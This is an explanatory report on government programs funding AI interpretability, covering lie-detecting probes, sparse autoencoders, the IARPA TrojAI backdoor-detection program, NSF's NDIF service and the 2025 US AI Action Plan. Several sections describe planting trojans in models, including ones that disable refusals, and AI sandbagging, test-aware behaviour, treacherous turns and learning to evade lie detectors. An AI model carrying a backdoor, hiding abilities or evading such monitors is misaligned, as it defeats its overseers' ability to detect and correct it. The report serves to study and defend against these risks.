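# Government research programs that name AI interpretability as a safety priority

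## What interpretability research does and how governments fund it

Interpretability research explains why an AI system behaves as it does, either by studying its internal workings or by systematically testing its inputs and outputs. Since 2025, several governments have named it a priority for AI safety and security, including the United States, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and the United Kingdom, through its AI Security Institute. This research mostly concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

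### Why the code does not explain the behavior

If a bank's software refuses a loan and a programmer wrote its rules by hand, someone can open the code and find the rule responsible, such as one that refuses applicants whose income is below a certain figure. A neural network's code contains no such rule. It describes a generic calculation that multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers, applies a simple function, and repeats the process with the result. The numbers in the tables, called weights, determine what the network does. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. A large model has many billions of weights.

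Anyone who has a neural network's weights can print every one and repeat the calculation exactly, but researchers lack an account of what the numbers mean. While the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Most activations don't correspond to one nameable thing. An activation often rises for several unrelated things, and a concept usually appears as a pattern across many activations.

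Ordinary testing checks a network's outputs on chosen inputs without examining how the network produces them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible texts of 100 words, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them, and testers must assume that the network works the same way on the rest. Interpretability research looks for evidence on whether that assumption holds. For example, if a loan model rejects applicants because of their debts, its decisions on new applicants are fairly predictable. A model that relies instead on a postcode that happened to correlate with debt in the test data may score just as well but make mistakes in another city.

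### Four methods

Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions are white-box methods, which use a model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Much of the white-box work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the parts of a network that cause a given behavior.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as whether a statement is a lie. Training and running a probe takes little compute, so it is a good candidate for monitoring a model while people use it.

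A sparse autoencoder addresses the mixed meanings of single activations by training a second network to rewrite the first one's activations as combinations of many features, with few active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it, for example "legal language". Training rewards accurate rewriting and penalizes having many features active, but the penalty can damage the features. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on the subject, lists features with "holes" among the known faults. For example, if one feature represents animals and another represents dogs, activating both for a sentence about a dog incurs a larger penalty than activating one. The animal feature may therefore stay inactive for dogs, and a researcher who relied on it to find every animal would miss them.

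In a causal intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations while it is running and observes the effect on the output. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", runs it again with the Colosseum in place of the tower, and copies some activations from the second run into the first. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carry information that determines the answer. If the answer stays Paris, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may hold the same information. Researchers can also add a fixed pattern to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction, a method called steering. UK AISI thinks steering might help draw out abilities that a model conceals, but judges that early studies have not yet shown any such method to be reliable.

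Black-box analysis varies the inputs and compares the outputs. To find out whether the loan model uses the postcode, a researcher can change the postcode, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. This is also a causal experiment, but on the input. With a language model, a researcher can also ask about the same fact many times in different words and look for contradictions. UK AISI proposes combining this questioning with monitoring of activations, because questions can target a specific proposition, while a white-box method might still work on a model that lies convincingly. Black-box analysis is often the only option for outsiders, because companies rarely share the weights of their leading commercial models.

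### A probe worked by hand

The simplest common probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations (the activation vector), w is the list of the probe's weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that a statement is a lie. Researchers train the probe without changing the model. They run the model on statements that they have labeled as lies or as honest, store the activations, and search for the w and b that bring p close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest ones.

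Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If x = (2, 1) and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then w·x = 2×2 + (−1)×1 = 3. Adding b gives 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe estimates an 88% chance of a lie.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the pattern a probe detects by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes. Suppose these two activations affect the rest of the model's computation only through one sum, the first number plus twice the second. For (2, 1) that sum is 4. If researchers replace the activations with (0.4, 1.8), the probe's calculation becomes 2×0.4 − 1.8 − 1 = −2, and sigmoid(−2) is about 0.12, so the probe's output changes from probable lie to probable honesty. But 0.4 + 2×1.8 is still 4, so the model gives the same answer as before. The probe detected a pattern that accompanied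 lying in the training examples but plays no part in producing the answer.

A probe trained to detect lies can easily learn to detect something else, because labeled lies tend to differ from honest statements in other ways too. They may be less plausible, or concern different subjects. UK AISI raises a subtler version of the problem, in which a probe meant to track what a model represents as true may instead track what the model represents its user as believing. A probe that detects only a correlate of lying can still work as an alarm while the correlation holds. But it may fail without warning on new kinds of input, and removing the pattern it detects would not stop the lying. High accuracy on labeled statements does not show which kind of probe researchers have, so to make a causal claim they also need to alter the pattern and see how the model's behavior changes.

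### The safety argument

The basic argument for interpretability research is that a model that behaves well in tests may still have a hidden aim or ability, which examining its internals might reveal.

One model may behave well everywhere, while another with the same design behaves well only when its input looks like a test, or deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The two can produce identical results on the test, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. But because they share a design and behave differently elsewhere, the difference must lie in their weights, where a good enough inspection could find it.

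Almost all the doubt is about whether detectors can be "good enough". Even if a model's internal numbers differ when it lies, there are billions of them, and people may not be able to recognize the difference. UK AISI treats it as an open question whether there is any "universal" lying mechanism that a model must use whenever it deceives. If there is none, a detector may catch one way of lying and miss another. It is also unclear whether detectors developed on weaker models will work on stronger ones, whose concepts may be unfamiliar to people. Training can also make a detector less useful. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the detector, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it, because the detector's verdicts can leak into the training data by other routes.

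Interpretability researchers make limited claims for their field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, says progress should bring "greater assurance over AI system behavior", but that the methods need conceptual and practical improvement before many of the benefits can arrive. UK AISI says interpretability "may be crucial" as models grow more sophisticated. These are reasons to fund the research, but relying on the tools would require a stronger case.

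### The agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Defense Department agency that funds risky technical research with possible military uses. It runs no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, hired for a few years at a time, design the programs and choose universities and companies to do the work.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent US agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. Outside scientists review the proposals, and NSF staff decide which ones to fund.

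The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, does research and funds research by others. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

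CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has had three names in three years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The center stayed within NIST, which still used the name CAISI on July 23, 2026, when it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its name almost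 certainly changed between the order and October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one.

Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI" instead of the new term "SI". NIST's recent documents use "SI" for what "AI" covered before, without implying that a system exceeds human abilities.

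NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the center, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of the six mentions interpretability. The closest task is searching for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems. White-box methods would be an obvious choice for this wherever the weights are public.

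### How the money moves

A government can name interpretability in a strategy document without spending any money on it. Funding starts only once an agency has a budget and chooses a legal form for spending it, and the form affects what the government gets in return.

A grant supports work for a public purpose. Researchers propose a question, reviewers judge it, and the winners usually publish their findings but don't have to deliver a working product. NSF normally funds research this way. If an agency expects to take a substantial part in the research, US law requires it to use a cooperative agreement, which is otherwise much like a grant. Grants suit open questions, such as why sparse autoencoders develop holes, but are a poor fit for a customer who needs a lie detector by a given date.

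In a contracted program, the agency starts from its own goal. A DARPA program manager typically publishes a call describing a technical problem, picks several competing teams, and ties their funding to milestones. Teams that miss milestones can lose their funding between phases, and the agency often pays a separate group to test what the others build. The agency may use an ordinary procurement contract, which buys work for the government's own use, or a more flexible agreement outside the usual purchasing rules. Either way, it has to specify more in advance than it would with a grant, and may specify the wrong thing.

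Requests for information and requests for comment do not provide funding, though their announcements are easy to mistake for it. In a request for information, an agency publishes questions, and companies and researchers reply at their own expense. Their replies may shape a later program. A request for comment works similarly, except that the agency has already written a draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for instance, NIST invites comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

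In-house research is work by the government's own staff. NIST lists CAISI evaluations of several Chinese models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, and one of the tests measured how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The success rate is useful to a security agency but does not explain how the model succeeds, so money budgeted for such evaluations does not fund interpretability research. Agencies can also bring in partners without paying them. CAISI has a research and development agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. Under this type of agreement, a US government laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but no money.

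Staff who do this research in-house may get access to models that companies would not give to a university, but the agency controls publication. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reported that by November officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST published the draft guidance on uplift later that month, so the center has not stopped publishing entirely, but guidance on how to run tests does not replace the test results.

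## US programs before 2025: explanations for users, hidden triggers and shared research tools

US agencies were funding interpretability research years before the AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA first funded work on explaining AI systems to their users. The intelligence agencies then funded research on detecting sabotage hidden in trained models. NSF funded safety research and a shared service that lets academics experiment on models too large for their own computers.

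### Explanations for the people who use a system

DARPA ran its Explainable AI program, XAI, from May 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described the aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that persuades an analyst to accept a wrong answer does harm. A good explanation should raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong.

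Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions that users have about AI systems, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" Explaining a single decision can answer the first question, but the second concerns every input the system might receive.

In the call for proposals quoted in the forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, DARPA set two kinds of problem. Some systems would classify events in a mixture of media, as an intelligence analyst does, and others would choose actions for an autonomous vehicle or robot in simulated missions. By the end of the program, DARPA wanted a toolkit of software modules that other developers could build on.

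DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It expected deep neural networks to be the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, to be easy to explain but less accurate. Matt Turek, who managed the program in its later years, showed a chart of this trade-off in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. The chart is labeled "notional", so it illustrates an assumption, not a measurement. According to *XAI* (2022), a synopsis from DOT&E, the Defense Department's operational testing office, DARPA wanted a portfolio of methods so that developers could choose their own balance.

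Some teams altered deep networks so that the networks learned more explainable features or produced explanations along with their answers. Others worked on types of models whose structure is easier to read. Another strategy, model induction, treats the system as a black box. Researchers run the system on many inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs. For a bank's loan model, this might produce a handful of readable rules that match the model's decisions on 97 of 100 applications. However, the other three may be the unusual cases for which someone most needs an explanation.

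XAI's teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Turek counted 1,900 whom researchers guided through the experiment and 10,800 who worked alone, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In a simple study of this kind, one group sees the AI's answers, another sees the answers with explanations, and researchers compare how well each group does the task. Researchers can also ask people to predict what the AI will do, which tests whether they understood the AI or merely liked the explanation.

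Rutgers University and GE Healthcare asked radiologists to predict the answers of an AI system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images. The system explained each answer with a few example images, which an algorithm had chosen as the best for teaching a person why the system decided as it did. The radiologists predicted the system's answers better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. This suggests that they had learned something about the system itself, including its mistakes, rather than just making their own diagnosis and assuming the system would agree.

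The overall results were less encouraging. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but preference is weak evidence that the explanations helped. Turek concluded that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. This effort is a problem because users don't know in advance when the AI is wrong. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a user has to study 100 explanations to benefit from about five.

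Some of the techniques had other uses. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct it when it wasn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Another Berkeley project let users advise a self-driving car in words, which raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

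*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* lists lessons from one XAI team's work, including that explanations need to be "highly tailored" to their scenario. If that is right, a general toolkit can meet only some of users' needs. The team also found that many agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, scored well but were too brittle to explain. An explanation of such an agent's action may stop being true after a small change in its surroundings.

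Researchers continued to use XAI's methods but often dropped its practice of testing them on people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later surveyed papers on explainable AI and found that the explanations often had not been tried on any humans. In 2026 DARPA, with NSF and CAISI, again called for such testing in AI Forge, which uses the term "operational interpretability" for explanations that are tested and useful to the people operating a system.

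### Deciding whether a model contains a hidden trigger

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program in February 2019. A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a car maker's training data and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model would still read ordinary stop signs correctly, and it would pass its tests because the testers wouldn't know to include the sticker.

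The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the work from its start in 2020. IARPA assumed a buyer who has a finished model but cannot inspect its training data or how it was trained. Four teams, led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International, wrote detectors. NIST and its partners trained many models, planted trojans in some of them, and tested the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Each detector had to return the probability that a model contained a trojan. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

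NIST first scored the detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For a clean model the penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's estimated probability of a trojan, so an estimate of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 and an estimate of 0.99 gets 4.6. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties that the program switched to the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

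A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms in practice. In one team's evaluation, mostly on TrojAI models, 1,932 of 3,839 models had trojans, but the share is presumably tiny among the models a real buyer considers. If it is 1 in 1,000, a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will flag about 100 clean models out of 1,000 and, most likely, the one with a trojan.

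#### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, sometimes in a predictable way. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class that converts an image's features into a score for that class. If the sticker has to make the model classify any image as a speed limit sign, the speed limit row must respond positively to a much wider range of features than the other rows. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego therefore added up the weights in each row and checked whether one total was an outlier.

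Other teams computed hundreds of simple statistics on the weights, such as the mean and the largest value in each layer, and used them to train a classifier on models known to be clean or poisoned. The method is fast because it doesn't require running the model being inspected. But the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks that do the same thing can have their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference. On small digit-recognition networks from an outside competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On a group of TrojAI models, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models had started from the same pretrained weights, so their weights already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

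Weight analysis worked very well in some rounds and poorly in others. ICSI's trojan detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first set of malware detectors and 0.72 on the third. Reese and colleagues found that performance tended to fall as models grew, because a large network doing a simple task has many spare weights across which a trojan can be thinly spread. Such a detector also gives the buyer only a probability, which makes it hard to prove to a supplier that anything is wrong.

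#### Trigger reconstruction

Trigger reconstruction, which the program called trigger inversion, produces better evidence. The investigator places a random patch on many ordinary images and calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answers. The investigator then repeatedly adjusts the pixels, looking for the smallest patch that makes the model classify all the images as, for example, speed limit signs, and does the same for every other class. In a clean model, the patch usually has to be large. If a small patch is enough for one class, the model probably has a trojan, and the patch approximates its trigger.

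Trying every possibility is slow. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for one object detection model, but the program allowed only ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. In a later object detection round, the team's method scored 0.93, against 0.75 for ICSI's weight statistics. Text is a further difficulty because words can't be adjusted slightly. The team therefore replaced each word with a list of adjustable probabilities over the whole vocabulary and took the most likely words at the end.

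Clean models also set off these detectors. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to call anything on grass a cow, so a patch of grass acts as a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call such accidental triggers "natural trojans". They are false alarms if the aim is to catch a saboteur, but a buyer may still want to know about them because an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it.

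#### Language models

According to the final report, two teams' methods scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the round on pretrained language models. But its executive summary describes today's largest models as "an unsolved security challenge" for which traditional detection is obsolete.

The perfect scores came on a narrow version of the problem, in which the planted trojans made a model produce a fixed sentence after a fixed trigger phrase. The Purdue and Massachusetts team noticed that a model trained this way learns to continue the sentence with great confidence once it has begun, even without the trigger. So their detector, BAIT, tries every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible first word after a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 over 125 models, against 0.61 for the older methods the team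 adapted for comparison. But attackers can also use trojans that leave no single sentence to recover. Reese and colleagues describe trojans that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, and switch off a model's refusals.

Even triggers that are fixed sentences are harder to find when the trojan is less reliable. NIST had included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker trojans had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. Still, an attacker has reason to use a weaker trojan, because a trigger that works one time in three is good enough for someone who can try it repeatedly. The program also left out language models with more than about seven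 billion parameters (weights), which excludes every leading model.

### Probes and autoencoders on planted triggers

TrojAI's evaluators also tried two methods from mechanistic interpretability research, with the advantage that they knew exactly what they were looking for.

Using sparse autoencoders, the evaluators compared a clean question-answering model with one that had a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 12 layers. Many of the features were readable and seemed to represent concepts such as quantity or past time. The evaluators then recorded which features were active for neutral words, such as the name of a city, in texts with and without the trigger. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both cases by the number active in either. For example, if each text activates 30 features and 20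 are common to both, the overlap is 20/40, or 0.5.

If the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature, the trigger should have lowered the overlap specifically in the poisoned model, and in several layers it did. But the overlap was also lower when the evaluators compared harmless texts with each other, including some with the control word "talkative", so they could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. The test used only one poisoned model, so it is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. It does show that without the control word, a researcher could easily have reported finding a trojan feature.

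Linear probes did much better. The evaluators trained them on 40 language models, using the difference between the average activations when the trojan was active and when it was not. With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Detection was usually close to its best by the fourth of 32 layers. The results depended heavily on how the trojan was planted. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce its sentence immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the sentence could come at any later point.

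A probe on the model's input scored well just by recognizing the last word of the trigger phrase. In one version of the experiment, the evaluators controlled for this by ending the clean texts with the same word. That probe then did no better than chance, and only probes on later layers succeeded.

These probes are much less useful to a buyer than one would expect from their scores, because training one requires examples in which the trojan is active, and anyone who has those already knows the trigger. The experiment does show that a planted behavior leaves a clear trace in the activations, but finding that trace without labeled examples remains an unsolved problem.

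### Removing a trojan, and the end of TrojAI

In its last year, TrojAI turned to repairing compromised models, since discarding an expensive model is wasteful. The program measured success by "fidelity", the share of the attack's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that survives. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and keeps 90% of the accuracy, its fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry on a December 2024 leaderboard for language models scored about 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

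TrojAI had ended by January 2026, when IARPA published the final report. Its public datasets remain in use, and the report mentions other DARPA and IARPA programs that will continue the work. CAISI also pursues the same aim by searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Of the four programs, TrojAI produced the most usable evidence, because its detectors were tested on hidden cases with known answers, which makes their failures as informative as their successes.

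### Safety grants with philanthropic money

NSF took a broader approach. In February 2023 it published the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a program it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers. That is a large contribution, given that the program's first announced awards totaled $10.9 million by NSF's figures.

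Applicants had to do more than make systems more accurate or efficient. In its call, NSF wrote that safety requires systems that are robust to extreme events, and monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". Probes could help with this monitoring, but so could a simple check for unusual inputs, which explains nothing about the model.

The $10.9 million went to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, described three of them: safety-aware learning algorithms, a reinforcement learning method, and a framework for training systems to meet a written specification. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that one award at the University of Pennsylvania was for connecting the design of a system before use with its adaptation afterwards. These projects are about building safe systems rather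 than explaining models that have already been trained, so the program's spending counts as safety funding but not as interpretability funding.

The second and last deadline for proposals passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### Remote access to the inside of large models

NSF's clearest investment in interpretability came a few months later and paid for equipment and software. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) announced the project in May 2024. The computer scientist David Bau leads the project, which is building the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large language models and lets researchers see and change what happens inside them. NSF said the grant was $9 million and that academics had no comparable access to the internal computations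 of leading models.

The obstacle is partly memory. A model with 405 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Well-equipped laboratories use 80-gigabyte processors, and they would need at least 11 of them just to load the model. Companies will run such models for a fee, but their ordinary services return only the output.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how the service gets around this. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using software called NNsight, specifying which activations to read or change and where in the model to do so. The laptop records these instructions in a small file and sends it to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already loaded. The server runs the model on the researcher's text, carries out each instruction when the computation reaches the right layer,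 and sends back only the results the researcher asked to keep. Because many people share the same loaded copy, nobody has to pay for a private one.

In one example, the researchers give an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the words "The truth is the" and set three activations in a middle layer to 10, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code, and the same approach works on much larger models. Users can also add their own components or train parts of a model remotely. An earlier system, Petals, also spread large models across shared machines, but custom changes were slow because each one required sending the activations back to the user.

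Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to close a gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the ones that people use. In a sample of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models were available by then. They blame engineering and computing costs in part, which seems right, but cheap access to large models removes only one of the reasons for studying small ones. It is also easier to check a new method on a small model, and a graduate student can repeat the experiment many times in an afternoon.

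NSF funds NDIF through a cooperative agreement. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of federal awards, shows that NSF's commitments had grown from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643, about two-thirds of the $9 million announced. According to NDIF, its computing power comes from Delta, an NSF-funded system at the University of Illinois. NDIF is recruiting users through a network of 63 universities and colleges.

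NSF has funded a research tool, and its value depends on how researchers use it. An academic can use the service to test whether a lie detector still works on a much larger open model, which is a real advance on testing it only on a small one. The service cannot be used to test the detector on a model whose weights are secret.

### From explaining a decision to looking for hidden behavior

XAI and TrojAI overlapped and for a while worked together. A Carnegie Mellon University team used an XAI tool to look for trojans in image classifiers. The tool altered images until the classifier changed its answer. A person then looked through the results for anything suspicious, such as a recurring patch of color, cropped it out and tried it on other images. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The team also found that an approximate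 trigger was enough to set off the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

In TrojAI, the person reading an explanation is an inspector who suspects the model, whereas XAI mostly assumed a user who wants to rely on it. An explanation of one decision helps the inspector little unless it leads to other inputs on which the model misbehaves. The programs also judged success differently. XAI's researchers had to ask whether people did better with an explanation, which depended on the person and the task. TrojAI's evaluators knew which models they had poisoned, so they could check whether a detector had classified each one correctly.

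That clean standard limits evaluators to testing for behavior they know how to plant. Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to get around this limit using "treacherous turns", in which an agent behaves well until it can gain from misbehaving. The evaluators built simulated environments that rewarded such a turn, but no agent learned it on its own. Planting the behavior deliberately was easy. The program therefore produced detectors for sabotage, but no natural example for testing whether they would also catch a hidden aim that a model had picked up in training.

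Researchers are still interested in users. Reese and colleagues' list of needs for future research includes detection methods that present their findings in a form human operators can interpret. An officer told only that a model has an 80% chance of containing a trojan still has to decide whether to use it, and would want to know what the trigger might be and what the model would do.

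## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

In July 2025 the White House named interpretability as a priority for several agencies when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which President Trump had ordered in January. Earlier US programs had each belonged mainly to one agency. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the AI adviser; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter.

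Most of the plan is about building and selling AI faster, with less regulation, more data centers and more exports. One short section is titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

### What the White House asked for

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, says that developers understand large language models in general terms but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes a model's behavior hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defense, national security and "other applications where lives are at stake". The plan argues that breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States use AI more fully in those areas.

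The White House was worried about AI systems that people can't rely on, whether or not they are deceptive. This differs somewhat from the usual safety argument, which is that a model may have a hidden aim that only its internals would reveal. The White House also moves quickly from explaining a system's behavior to predicting it, although, as in DARPA's XAI program, users can't tell from an explanation of one decision when the system will fail.

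The section does not define interpretability, control or robustness. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a staff briefing paper for a hearing, later described interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as keeping them under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. An agency can make progress on one without the others. For example, a filter that blocks malicious prompts makes a chatbot more robust but does not explain how it works, so money spent under this heading does not necessarily fund interpretability.

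The White House recommended three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
- The next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP uses to guide federal spending on AI research, should make "fundamental advancements" in these subjects a priority.
- The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, should coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative". Academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

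Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* described such hackathons as open invitations to outside experts to attack a system without damaging it and report what they find. The Defense Department had run a similar competition, Hack the Pentagon, since the last year of the Obama administration. Hackathons are better at finding failures than at explaining them. If a student discovers that a nonsense phrase makes a model reveal a password, the agency learns of a vulnerability, but someone still has to work out why the phrase works. Participants who can only type prompts and read answers would also be limited to black-box methods.

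The interpretability section gives no funding amount or deadline, and the word "invest" appears only in its heading. It also doesn't say which agency should lead the hackathon. Other parts of the plan are more specific. The section on evaluations, for example, calls for meetings under CAISI at least twice a year.

### What a plan can and cannot do

Breaking Defense noted that the plan only "recommends" actions, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals". The plan is neither a law nor an executive order, but President Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, which agencies must follow. According to the House committee's paper, they dealt with ideological neutrality in the language models that the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centers; none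 was about interpretability.

The president can request money for research, but only Congress can appropriate it. An agency that already has a suitable budget can act on a recommendation by changing what it funds. DARPA can do this, and it later cited the plan's recommendation as the basis for AI Forge (DARPA, 2026). An agency with no money to spare has to drop other work or wait for a later budget.

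The White House can also influence what agencies ask for. In September 2025, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, sent agency heads a memo that put AI and quantum computing at the top of the research priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Axios reported in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). That fiscal year began in October 2026, more than 14 months after the plan came out. "AI" is also so broad a priority that a chemistry program using AI to design materials would satisfy it.

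### Where the wording came from

OSTP asked for public comments before it wrote the plan and received more than 10,000. Several organizations had asked for something like the plan's interpretability section.

The Federation of American Scientists made a "Public-Private National Initiative for AI Explainability" the first of its proposals for the plan. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wanted the plan based on principles including transparency and explainability. CDT (2025) argued that these principles already had bipartisan support and traced them partly to executive orders from President Trump's first term. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote that the United States must ensure that powerful systems "are reliable and stay under human control". In the same comment, ARI (2025) said the government should fund "neglected basic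 science".

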